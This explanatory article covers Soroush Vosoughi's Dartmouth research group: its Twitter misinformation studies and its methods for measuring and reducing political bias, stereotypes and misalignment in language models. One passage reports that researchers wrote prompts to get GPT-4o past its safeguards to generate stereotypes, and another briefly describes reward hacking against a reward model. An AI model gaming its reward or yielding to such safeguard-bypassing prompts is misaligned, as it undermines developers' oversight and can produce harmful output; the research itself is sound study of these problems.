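# Soroush Vosoughi's research group at Dartmouth on language models and society

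## What does Vosoughi's group study, and how did it come to study language models?

Soroush Vosoughi is an associate professor of computer science at Dartmouth College, where he leads the Minds, Machine, and Society group. The group works mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and converse. The group says on its department web page that it wants to understand and reduce the models' "anti-social tendencies", by which it means promoting stereotypes, spreading toxicity (abusive or hateful language) and departing from human values. It also uses language models to study polarisation, propaganda, rumours and hate speech among people. That work is part of computational social science, which uses large datasets and computer models to study social behaviour.

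Ruibo Liu, a graduate student in the class of 2023, worked with Vosoughi on political bias in language models and on training them to follow human values. Ivory Yang, a PhD candidate, works on Indigenous and endangered languages. Weicheng Ma and Chunhui Zhang are frequent co-authors on the Dartmouth publication list, which also includes work on medicine and on models that handle images and video. The group has received funding from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, nonprofits such as the John Templeton Foundation, and Google and Amazon, which both build language models.

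### Rumours and elections on Twitter

Vosoughi earned his three degrees at MIT, the last in 2015, and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. He studied Twitter in those years. In 2018 he told MIT News that Twitter had become "our main source of news" during the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, and that he had realised much of what he was reading there was rumour. He and Deb Roy, who directed the Laboratory for Social Machines at the MIT Media Lab, built a program that identifies rumours on Twitter.

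Roy's laboratory was well placed for such work because Roy was also Twitter's chief media scientist (MIT News, 2016) and the laboratory had access to everything people posted on the platform, about 500 million tweets a day (MIT Media Lab, 2017). During the 2016 presidential campaign, the laboratory ran the Electome project, with Vosoughi as technical director. His team of graduate and undergraduate students wrote software that found and sorted tweets about the election. The outputs MIT Media Lab lists include the sub-topics within each debate, the most influential voices, and the level of "incivility", which covered profanity, insults, violence and slurs. The Commission on Presidential Debates took the project on as an official partner. The project gave journalists a dashboard and gave the moderators data and suggested questions.

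### The 2018 study of true and false news

Vosoughi's best-known paper, *The spread of true and false news online*, appeared in *Science* in March 2018. It compared how true and false claims travelled on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Vosoughi wrote it with Roy and Sinan Aral, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Twitter supplied the data and funding.

The three researchers started from the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed 95 to 98% of the time. They looked for English-language replies on Twitter that linked to one of these sites, then collected the tweet each reply was answering and all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, which are unbroken chains of retweets from one original tweet. Some 3 million people had tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times in these cascades. If ten people post the same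 rumour independently and nobody retweets them, the rumour has ten cascades of size one. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the figure as "~126,000 stories", but it counts cascades, as the press release states (MIT Sloan, 2018), and the number of separate claims is smaller.

The team measured each cascade's size (how many users took part), depth (the number of retweet steps from the original) and maximum breadth (the most users at any one step). It also measured structural virality, which is low when one account broadcasts to many people and high when many users pass the claim on to others.

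False claims spread more than true ones on all four measures. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten. False political news spread further than any other kind of false news. People who spread false news had fewer followers, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than those who spread true news, so larger followings could not explain the gap. The team estimated that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, holding constant the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status.

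Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether novelty might explain why people would prefer false rumours. They sampled about 5,000 users and compared the topics of the rumours these users retweeted with those of the tweets they had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. The false rumours were further from what the users had already seen. Replies to false rumours also contained more words of surprise and disgust. They do not claim that novelty causes retweeting, and their design could not have shown it. A later analysis, *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, also found that false rumours used more words of disgust, fear and surprise, and that their cascades lasted about 150 hours on average, against 72 for true ones.

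Fact-checkers choose what they check, which could have skewed the sample. Three undergraduates therefore judged another 13,240 cascades, all from rumours that no fact-checking organisation had examined. The three agreed on 90% of these cascades. False rumours again spread further and faster.

The finding on bots drew attention because Congress was then hearing testimony about automated accounts. The researchers had removed suspected bots before their main analysis. When they put them back, true and false news both sped up, by roughly the same amount. They concluded that people, more than bots, account for the difference in how true and false news spread, and that policy should include measures aimed at people, such as labels. Bots can still be active in spreading false news without causing that difference. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* reports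 that, in the five months before the election, automated accounts that spread fake news were much more active than those that spread other news.

### How the result has held up

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander made the most useful correction in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader because they are large, so Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, their patterns of spread were indistinguishable, according to Stanford's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). The remaining difference is that each person is more likely to pass on a falsehood. False stories therefore tend to have larger cascades, which are deeper and broader, and a platform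 that flags long retweet chains would slow true news just as much.

The chains themselves are also uncertain, because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to guess who saw the claim from whom. The 2018 team used a method that assumes nobody retweets a post from an account they do not follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under other assumptions. For cascades of roughly 100 users or more, the old and new versions overlapped by less than 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical. Depth, breadth and virality all changed with the assumptions. The figures on size and on the time to reach 1,500 people are more reliable, because they depend only on who retweeted and when.

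In 2018 nobody outside the company could see how Twitter ranked posts. The platform, by then on its way to becoming X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt it in a simulation. For each candidate tweet the system predicts the probability *p* of every kind of reaction, multiplies each by a weight *w*, and adds them up:

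S = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

In 2023, Twitter's ranking system gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, and scored a tweet by multiplying the predicted chance of each reaction by its weight and adding the results. A tweet with a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a retweet and 20% of a like would score 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42. A tweet with no chance of a reply, but a 10% chance of a retweet and 64% of a like, would also score 0.42. Quick reactions such as likes can therefore make up for a lack of considered ones such as replies. This favours low-credibility sources, because among tweets with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of it for those sources and 46% for high-credibility ones. Changing the weights in the simulation had little effect on this advantage or increased it. Withholding a tweet's score until the system predicted enough replies and quotes reduced it.

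But this mechanism cannot explain much of the 2018 result. As DeVerna and colleagues point out, Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default for all users only in 2016, and the 2018 study's data begin ten years earlier. Li and Gao also label tweets by the source they link to, whereas the 2018 team judged each claim. People's preference for sharing falsehoods is still the best-supported explanation for the older data. On X today, the ranking rule probably adds to the effect of that preference.

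### From tweets to language models

Both the Electome and the rumour study depended on software that could sort huge amounts of text, and language models turned out to be very good at that. In one of the group's 2022 papers, Vosoughi and Prashanth Vijayaraghavan continued this line of work by building a language model that flags propaganda on Twitter and identifies the technique, such as a strawman argument or whataboutism. It collects its own training examples by searching for replies in which one user accuses another of using such a technique. This means the researchers don't have to label tweets by hand. It also avoids the biases of hired labellers, though it presumably introduces the biases of people who argue on Twitter.

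But language models also produce text, which can contain the same faults that the group had been looking for in tweets. Vosoughi uses the term "social natural language processing" for both analysing and generating text about social and political issues. By 2021 he and Liu had published a method for measuring and reducing political bias in a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Language models do not always behave as people do. *MOSAIC* (2025) describes a simulated social network whose users are language-model agents, each playing a role over many turns. The simulation did not reproduce the 2018 result. True news drew more engagement than false news in all four settings, including the one without fact-checking. The researchers suspect this is because the agents skip posts they are unsure of and because commercial models are trained to be safe and helpful, but they tested neither explanation. If the second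 is right, the agents' behaviour depends considerably on training that developers gave the models after they had learned to predict text.

### How developers train a language model

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text, cut into pieces that are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece. The training software then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually follows. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. The software repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. To write, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts the next one.

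Training does not distinguish good patterns from bad ones. If "the nurse said that" comes before "she" more often than before "he" in the training text, a model lowers its penalty by predicting "she", so it learns the stereotype the same way it learns grammar.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wants civil answers collects examples of them and trains the model on those. This trains the model to imitate the examples but gives it no feedback on which of its own answers are poor.

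Reinforcement learning supplies that information. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model to predict them. This reward model scores the first model's answers during training. Its scores only estimate what the raters would think, so a model trained against them for long enough may learn to produce answers that score well but that the raters would have disliked.

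### What Vosoughi has said in public

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Vosoughi gave an interview for Dartmouth's *As AI Talks, People Are Beginning to Listen*. He said language models will reflect "what they see in their training data—biases, toxicity, and all". He expected companies to put the models into public products before long, and wanted researchers to have tools for finding and correcting harmful behaviour when that happened. He said human values are hard to encode because they differ between regions, cultures and languages and change over time. He proposed borrowing well-known principles from moral philosophy, such as the greatest good for the greatest number. Such principles give researchers something definite to train on, but they do not settle whose values a model should follow.

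Vosoughi described the group's work similarly in Dartmouth's *Exploring Language Use Through the Lens of AI*, an undated admissions interview on a page that carries the September 2025 magazine issue. In that interview, the "antisocial tendencies" are stereotyping, bias and hate speech, which the group aims to measure, understand and mitigate. He also expressed interest in what machine learning can teach researchers about how people use language. Neither interview discusses human extinction or laws to regulate AI.

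In July 2026, Vosoughi again discussed misinformation, this time in a language that AI researchers have mostly neglected. Fabrice Niyigaba, a Dartmouth undergraduate from Rwanda, led a project on propaganda in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. It is one of the Bantu languages, which some 350 million Africans speak. In *KinyaProp*, Niyigaba, Yang and Vosoughi (2026) present what they believe is the first dataset of its kind for any Bantu language. Dartmouth's *Working to Combat Propaganda in Overlooked Languages* (2026) describes how they made it. Three native speakers in Rwanda trained for three months and then marked up more than 600 news articles. A passage went into the dataset if at least two of them agreed that it was propaganda or misinformation, classified under one or more of 16 techniques. Appeals to authority, such as praise for the government or its leader, were by far the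 most common technique.

Current language models did badly on the same task. They missed much of the propaganda and relied on individual words that looked loaded, which causes both false alarms and misses. For example, models flag *kwicwa n'inzara*, the ordinary phrase for being very hungry, because it contains the word for killing. In another article, a politician accused a rival party of crushing human rights, using a verb that suggests grinding something in a mortar. A Kinyarwanda speaker hears the violence in the verb, but ChatGPT interpreted it as a neutral word for "violation".

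KinyaProp is better understood as a dataset that others can use to build and test misinformation detectors, rather than a tool, which is Dartmouth's term. Dartmouth reports that chatbots detect misinformation in Kinyarwanda with high accuracy once they have KinyaProp, but the paper's abstract contains no such result. The abstract describes the models' performance as "extremely low and unstable" on techniques that depend on more than single words. Vosoughi's comments fit this view of KinyaProp. He said systems that seem capable in English may have "serious blind spots" in underrepresented languages, and suggested that carefully validated systems could point journalists and fact-checkers to suspect passages, with native-language experts making the final judgment.

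## How has the group measured and reduced bias in language models?

In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied political bias in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and proposed a way to measure such bias and a way to reduce it. In an example from their conference slides, GPT-2 continued "I'm from Massachusetts. I will vote" with "Hillary Clinton". An opening about a Republican named Amy also led to a vote for Clinton. The paper won an award at the AAAI conference on AI.

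### Measuring political bias

The team first trained a classifier, a program that scores a text from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They then wrote prompts with a blank and filled it with words for one of three attributes: gender (34 first names), location (the 50 US states) or topic (keywords such as "border wall" and "minimum wage"). Each attribute has several options, which for location are blue, red, leaning blue and leaning red, according to the 2016 election.

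Indirect bias measures how much the politics of the text depends on the option. For an option *o* of an attribute *A*, it is

B_indirect(*o*, *A*) = distance(scores for *o*, scores for all options of *A*)

The distance is a form of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one set would have to move to match those in the other. If GPT-2 writes about red states the same way it writes about all states together, the indirect bias of "red" is zero.

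Direct bias uses prompts that name a side, such as "My friend votes for Hillary because" and the same sentence with Trump. It is the gap between the indirect bias under liberal prompts (L) and under conservative ones (C):

B_direct = |B_indirect(L) − B_indirect(C)|

Some of the reported distances exceed 4, but two sets of scores between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart. The team must have used another scale somewhere, so the figures are useful for comparing versions of GPT-2 but mean little on their own.

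### Steering GPT-2 as it writes

Most existing methods for reducing bias required the original training data, which outsiders often can't access, or retraining the model, which is expensive. Liu and colleagues instead intervened while GPT-2 was generating text. Before GPT-2 selects each word, their software repeatedly adjusts the model's hidden states, the temporary numbers used to compute the probability of each possible next word. The software uses reinforcement learning to find adjustments that earn a higher reward, and the team tried two rewards.

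One relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that related words lie close together. The team picked 250 words typical of liberal news outlets and 250 typical of conservative ones. If *d*_L and *d*_C are a candidate word's total distances from the two lists, the reward is

D = *d*_L² + *d*_C² − |*d*_L − *d*_C|

The squared terms favour words far from both lists, and the last term penalises a word that is closer to one list than to the other.

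But a sentence can be partisan without containing a partisan word, so the other reward comes from a second classifier, which estimates which side the text so far is on. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the likelier side, the reward at each step is −log *p*. This is about 0.69 when *p* = 0.5 and only 0.01 when *p* = 0.99, so GPT-2 gets the largest reward for text that the classifier rates as equally likely to be on either side. The software averages this reward over the last few words, giving more weight to recent ones.

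Optimising either reward too strongly would produce nonsense. The software therefore maximises λR − KL, where R is the reward and KL measures how far the new word probabilities have drifted from GPT-2's. The weight λ halves when the drift is too large and doubles when it is very small. With debiasing, GPT-2 took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds to generate a text of about 100 words, compared with 0.8 seconds without it.

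### Results before and after

Both methods reduced average indirect bias for all three attributes:

| Attribute | Original GPT-2 | Word-list reward | Classifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Location | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 1.94 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

Immigration was the most biased topic, at 4.27, and the classifier reward reduced this to 0.33. Direct bias also fell, and for location the classifier reward reduced it from 0.63 to 0.08. The word lists were less dependable because they increased indirect bias on electoral topics, such as voter fraud, and social ones, such as abortion.

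The classifier's large advantage is suspect, though. The team used separate classifiers to give the reward and to measure bias, but trained both on the same news articles with the same labels. If both learned to associate some harmless feature of style with one side, removing that feature would improve the score without making the text fairer. A similar problem may arise when language models grade other models' answers.

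Human ratings are a better test. Liu and colleagues asked 170 people to rate texts from 1 (extremely unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased), without telling them which method had produced which text. The original GPT-2 averaged 4.72, the word-list version 4.15 and the classifier version 4.25. Both improvements are statistically significant but only about half a point. By the method's own measure, the classifier version had cut average indirect bias by 74% and the word-list version by 52%, but raters did not find the classifier version's texts any less biased than the word-list version's. The method probably reduces political bias, but by much less than that measure suggests.

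The effect on fluency is also uncertain. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model, rose from about 29 to more than 60. But the team computed it with models trained on GPT-2's original output, so any text unlike that output would score badly. Human readers rated the classifier version more readable than the original, giving it 4.93 out of 7 and the original 4.33.

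The indirect bias measure shows that texts about red states differ from the rest, but not in which political direction. The longer journal version, *Quantifying and Alleviating Political Bias in Language Models* (2022), added that GPT-2's text leaned mostly liberal and that naming a political side in the prompt had unequal effects for liberals and conservatives.

### What counts as unbiased text

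Liu and colleagues' main measure treats text as unbiased if its political leaning does not depend on the name, state or topic in the prompt. By this measure, a model that endorsed Clinton in every state would have no indirect bias. But Clinton did carry Massachusetts in 2016, so a model that predicts a Massachusetts voter will choose her reflects a real voting pattern. That is useful for a researcher simulating voters but objectionable in a chatbot advising them. In their slides, the team acknowledges that people sometimes want slanted text, and asks only that liberal and conservative prompts produce an equal slant.

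The midpoint also depends on the choice of training data. The classifiers learned from articles by ten American outlets, including CNN, NPR, Fox News and Breitbart, and each article was given its outlet's label, based on a Pew Research Center survey of news consumption. Text counts as neutral if a classifier cannot assign it to either group of outlets, so using another country's press would move the midpoint. The same kind of data can also be used to reverse an article's political slant. *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity* (Liu, Jia and Vosoughi, 2021) describes a model the group trained to neutralise a news article or turn one side's version into the other's.

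The team used a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older model that was not trained to hold a conversation, so its scores cannot be carried over to current chatbots. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) measured more recent chatbots in four ways, including comparing their wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress and giving them standard political orientation tests. Most of the chatbots leaned left. Rozado argues that orientation tests have biases of their own and that forcing a chatbot to pick from fixed answers is unlike the way people use it, so combining methods matters.

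Other researchers have looked for a better reference point. Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models with the votes of real parties, which at least shows whose politics a model is close to. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, found that models treat matching topics from opposing political sides differently, and trained them to be more consistent. This resembles direct bias and has the advantage of not requiring anyone to locate the political centre, though someone still has to decide which topics match. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and offers eight techniques for approximating it.

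The LLM Election Observatory, an MIT project, is a direct successor to the Massachusetts experiment (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Before the 2026 midterm elections, the team asked popular chatbots a fixed set of questions every few days and tracked how the answers varied with the user's location, party and identity.

### Finding stereotypes inside a model

The work on political bias changed what GPT-2 wrote without locating the source of the bias in the model. In *Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ma, Scheible and colleagues (2023) tried to find the parts of a model responsible for stereotypes. They examined attention heads, small components that determine how much each word in a text influences the model's treatment of the others. A model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 144 of them.

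The team trained a simple classifier on top of each model to recognise stereotypes, then switched heads on and off to see how its accuracy changed. A head's effect depends on which others are active, so they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. They put the heads in random order, added them one at a time and recorded how much accuracy changed when head *i* joined:

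Shapley value of *i* ≈ average of [accuracy with *i* and the heads before it − accuracy with only the heads before it]

The group averaged over 250 random orders. Across six models, about 15 to 30% of the attention heads accounted for most of the accuracy. The exact ranking of heads was less stable across datasets, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.42, but removing heads that ranked high on one dataset also reduced accuracy on the others.

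Recognising a stereotype is different from favouring one, so the team next removed the top-ranked heads and measured the models' own preferences. They used scores from *StereoSet* (2020), a collection of English test sentences. The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of cases in which a model finds the stereotypical sentence more likely than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The language score, *lms*, is the percentage in which it finds a sensible sentence more likely than an irrelevant one. The two combine into

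icat = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*) / 50

A model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60 would have an icat of 72, and a perfect model would have 100. Removing top-ranked heads raised icat in all six models. In T5-base, a Google model, removing 62 heads raised icat by 3.09 points and left *ss* 0.11 points from 50.

This is good evidence that the same heads help a model both to recognise stereotypes and to favour them. But removing these heads to reduce bias also makes the model worse at spotting stereotypes, which matters if the developer wants it to moderate content too. Ma and colleagues describe the effect on other abilities as harmless, and on most tests the loss was about two points or less, but RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, fell from 72.6 to 67.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. An *ss* of 50 is also only an average, so a model could reach it by favouring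 stereotypes about Muslims and reversing those about women.

### Stereotypes outside the English-speaking world

StereoSet and similar lists mostly record American stereotypes, and translating them does little to capture those of other cultures. Ma, Guerrerio and Vosoughi (2025), in *Scalable and Culturally Specific Stereotype Dataset Construction via Human-LLM Collaboration*, built a Spanish dataset, EspanStereo, for Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, Nicaragua and Spain. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose stereotypes about race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and age. GPT-4o normally refuses such requests, so they wrote prompts that got around its safeguards. For each country, five people born and raised there rated how common each stereotype was, from 1 to 5. The team discarded stereotypes with a median rating of 2 or less, which left 538. Local annotators then wrote five examples of each,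 2,690 in all.

Only 13% of these stereotypes also appear in CrowS-Pairs, another English list. The overlap with StereoSet is 9% in the paper's detailed breakdown and 5% in its text. It is low partly because StereoSet does not cover age or sexual orientation. Neither list would contain the Argentine stereotype that women are bad at barbecue, or the Colombian one that the Wayuu, an Indigenous people, are unwilling to develop their land. Any two of the five countries share at most about a fifth of their stereotypes. The claim that women are unsuited to careers in science and technology came up for several countries, but raters confirmed it only for Spain.

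EspanStereo largely answers the objection about culture, because local people decide which stereotypes are real. But they can only accept or reject stereotypes that GPT-4o proposes, so they never see any that it doesn't generate. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues avoided this problem by having 83 participants create and annotate 4,789 stereotype associations for 15 Latin American countries.

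Ma and colleagues suggest that other researchers could skip the human check, since raters in four of the countries confirmed 86 to 97% of the stereotypes GPT-4o proposed. But the results from Nicaragua are a strong reason to keep the check, because raters there confirmed 71% of the stereotypes overall and only 36% of those about race. They rejected many about immigrants from elsewhere in Latin America.

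The group tested EspanStereo on two older models, XLM-R and BETO. The heads that mattered differed between countries, and removing the most important ones brought *ss* closer to 50. However, the team used EspanStereo both to find the heads and to score the result, so it was again testing a method on the measure used to develop it. The results also don't show how current chatbots behave in Spanish. *SESGO* (2025) is more relevant to that question because it tests commercial models, using prompts built from popular Latin American sayings. It found that fixes tuned for English do not transfer well to Spanish.

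In *DECASTE* (2025), Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues tested several language models for open and implicit bias about caste, the system of inherited rank that still affects work, marriage and violence in India. The tests covered social and cultural life, the economy, education and politics. The models treated castes unequally, and the bias was especially high in comparisons of dominant castes with Shudras and Dalits, the groups at the bottom of the hierarchy.

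DECASTE measures this bias but does not remove it, and newer models still show it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a chatbot that linked a Dalit surname with community service and overcoming barriers, and an upper-caste surname with technological innovation and venture capital. Claude and Grok showed similar but weaker patterns. A filter for toxic language would miss this bias because text about community service is not abusive. India does not legally require companies to audit their models for caste bias.

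## How did Ruibo Liu and Vosoughi train models to follow human values?

Ruibo Liu was Vosoughi's doctoral student, and the two wrote more than 20 papers together between 2020 and 2024, according to Dartmouth's publication list. The earliest covered topics such as emoji, Instagram posts and offensive language. In *Data Boost* (2020), they used reinforcement learning to steer a language model into writing extra training examples. They used reinforcement learning again in 2021 to make GPT-2's text less partisan, and in 2022 they turned to human values more broadly.

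According to the Minds, Machines, and Society Group's news page, Liu interned at Microsoft Research in 2021 and at Google Brain from 2022, and defended his thesis in February 2024. In *Aligning Language Models with the Human World*, Liu (2024) proposes that language models should learn from experience of the world or from simulated social interaction, as well as from web text. On his undated web page, Liu says he is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and helped develop its Gemini and Gemma models.

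### Rewarding each step of a sentence

One test question asks which London station "in real life" serves Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "King's Cross Station" than to an answer explaining that Hogwarts is fictional. In *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training text, most of which contains either no value judgement or a bad one.

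Their method, Sensei, starts with a classifier trained to tell good answers from bad ones, which gives each finished answer a reward. A single score at the end doesn't show which words contributed to it, so Sensei adds a small component to GPT-2, the critic, which predicts at every word the reward the finished text will get. The other component, the actor, makes words with a higher predicted reward more likely. As in the 2021 work, Sensei penalizes the model when it drifts too far from the original GPT-2.

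The team tested Sensei on *Moral Stories*, a dataset of everyday situations with a moral and an immoral action for each. The classifier judged 93.5% of Sensei's outputs to be moral, compared with 55.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.4% after fine-tuning on the moral examples alone. But Liu and colleagues used the same classifier to give the rewards and to score the results. Human raters saw a much smaller difference, giving Sensei 5.25 out of 7, ordinary fine-tuning 4.77 and fine-tuning on moral examples 5.22. Leaving out the bad examples was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the improvement that raters noticed. Sensei had a clearer advantage on a dataset of toxic prompts, where it scored 5.61 and fine-tuning on good examples alone scored 5.25.

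### Learning to edit a bad answer

A model trained only on good answers can still go wrong when a user's message contains a bad one. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to repair bad answers in *Second Thoughts are Best*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. Each training example had a situation, a bad response and a good response. An algorithm then found the minimal chain of edits from the bad response to the good one, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word or part of a word.

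Suppose the bad response is "I will ignore my friend" and the good one is "I will help my friend". If every edit costs 1, the algorithm replaces "ignore" with "help", because deleting one word and inserting the other would cost 2. If a replacement costs 2, both options cost the same. The team ran the algorithm with five sets of costs, which produced several chains of edits for the same pair of responses and so more training data. They translated each chain into plain words and fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the edits and then the improved response.

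After this stage, the model's responses were often harmless but irrelevant. In one example, Jerry calls his new school friends pigs because they eat lunch together, and the model's correction was that Jerry tells them his favourite ice cream is chocolate. The team added reinforcement learning to make responses fit the situation, and tried two versions of it. For one, they trained a second model on good responses attached to the wrong situations. The software then maximises the average over the response of

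−log *p*_wrong + α log *p* − β KL

Here *p*_wrong is the probability that the second model gives to a word, *p* is the probability that the main model gives to it, and KL again measures drift. A word to which the second model gives a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1, while one at 0.1 adds 2.3, so the main model learns to avoid the kind of response that would suit any situation. The other version takes its reward from a classifier that estimates whether a response fits its situation. This version received the highest alignment ratings, shown here on a scale from 1 to 7:

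| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.96 |
| InstructGPT, prompted | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| DExperts | 4.47 | 4.68 | 4.30 |
| Second Thoughts, fine-tuning only | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| Second Thoughts, classifier reward | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |

MIC contains chatbot replies that follow or break moral rules of thumb, and the ETHICS examples are reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback to follow instructions. The version in this test had almost four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that outperformed it.

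That comparison doesn't show which training method is better, because Second Thoughts had trained on thousands of examples from each dataset, whereas InstructGPT only received a prompt such as "Make the following sentence to align with morality". Liu and colleagues deliberately put little effort into the prompts because ordinary users wouldn't either, which is a fair way to imitate casual use. DExperts is a better comparison because it also used GPT-2 and the same datasets. It steered the model with two others, one trained on good text and the other on bad. Second Thoughts still scored higher, by 0.38 points on Moral Stories and 1.27 on ETHICS.

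The ratings also varied with the raters' politics. The 297 raters, all American, placed themselves on a scale from 1 (Democrat) to 7 (Republican), and each step towards Republican was associated with a rating 0.16 points lower, holding age, education and other traits constant. Across the whole scale, the difference is almost a full point, more than the 0.65 by which Second Thoughts beat InstructGPT on Moral Stories. Liu and colleagues suggest that liberal raters may be more familiar with such tasks or that conservatives may be more sceptical of aligning models with human values. They ran this analysis only on their own method's edits, so Republicans may have rated every method lower. If so, the methods' ranking would be the same, but the scores would still depend on the mix of raters, of whom 48.5% were Democrats and 27.9% Republicans.

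The visible chain of edits is useful because a person can change one edit and let the model finish the rest. In one test case, Kevin sneaks snacks into a cinema. The model corrected this to Kevin asking his friend to bring him a snack, which raters gave 2.19 for alignment. When a person changed the edit so that the snack came later, the model added "after the movie", and the rating rose to 4.27. The example also shows that some of these "human values" are modest, since the dataset's preferred answer is that Kevin buys his snacks at the concession stand.

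### A society of 100 agents

Both methods need pairs of good and bad responses that people have written or labeled. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024), Liu, Yang and colleagues had language-model agents produce the examples instead. Liu and Vosoughi had already used simulation in *Mind's Eye* (2023), which grounds a model's reasoning in the physical world, according to the abstract on Google Research's *Ruibo Liu* page.

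The new method, Stable Alignment, begins with 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid. Each agent is a language model with a memory of its earlier answers. One agent receives a question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught, and drafts an answer. The software looks up the agent's answer to the most similar earlier question and adds it to the prompt, which keeps the agent's opinions consistent. Some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings. The first agent revises its answer using this feedback and stores the new version. Separate observer agents, which have no memory, rate the draft and the revision for alignment and for how engaging they are. The simulation ends when the product of these two ratings stops improving.

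The team ran three such societies, on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, with ChatGPT as the observer. The 9,662 questions came from a dataset Anthropic published for training models with human feedback. Liu and colleagues report 169,000 training samples from these simulations, although in their appendix they count about 42,000 in the first release of the data and 93,800 in the second.

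They used the samples to train Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, in three stages:

1. **Imitation:** the model sees several answers to the same question and learns to favour the one with the highest rating.
2. **Self-critic:** the model learns to write feedback that explains why an answer is good or bad.
3. **Realignment:** the model sees a question with a bad answer attached, and learns to write feedback followed by a better answer.

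### How the training penalises worse answers

Ordinary fine-tuning would use only the best answer in each group. Stable Alignment also uses the worse ones, through a contrastive loss, which compares how likely the model finds different answers. Let *J* be the usual −log *p* penalty for an answer, so that a higher *J* means the model finds the answer less likely, and let *r* be the answer's rating. The contrastive loss adds up, over every answer *i* except the best,

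max(*J*_best − *J*ᵢ + (*r*_best − *r*ᵢ) × *M*, 0)

The constant *M* converts a difference in ratings into a margin, which is how much less likely the worse answer has to be. Suppose the best answer has a loss of 1.8 and a rating of 6, a worse answer has a loss of 2.0 and a rating of 4, and *M* is 0.2. The margin is then 0.4, and the penalty is 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.4 = 0.2. Training raises the worse answer's loss, and the penalty disappears once that loss reaches 2.2. With a rating of 2, the worse answer would have a margin of 0.8, and its loss would have to reach 2.6. Lower-rated answers therefore have to become less likely before the penalty disappears.

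The full loss is *J*_best plus λ times the contrastive loss. The team set λ to 0.2, which gives 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.84 in the first example. Larger values made the model's text less fluent and lowered its alignment ratings. The pseudocode in the appendix differs slightly from the formula because it averages the differences before replacing negative values with zero. An answer to which the model already assigns a very low probability could then cancel the penalty for another that still has a high probability.

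The simulation finishes before training begins, so no reward model has to run during training. This saves memory, and training took about ten hours on eight graphics processors. The model also has less opportunity to exploit errors in the scores, because its new answers aren't scored during training. But errors in the agents' ratings still end up in the training data.

### Results under attack

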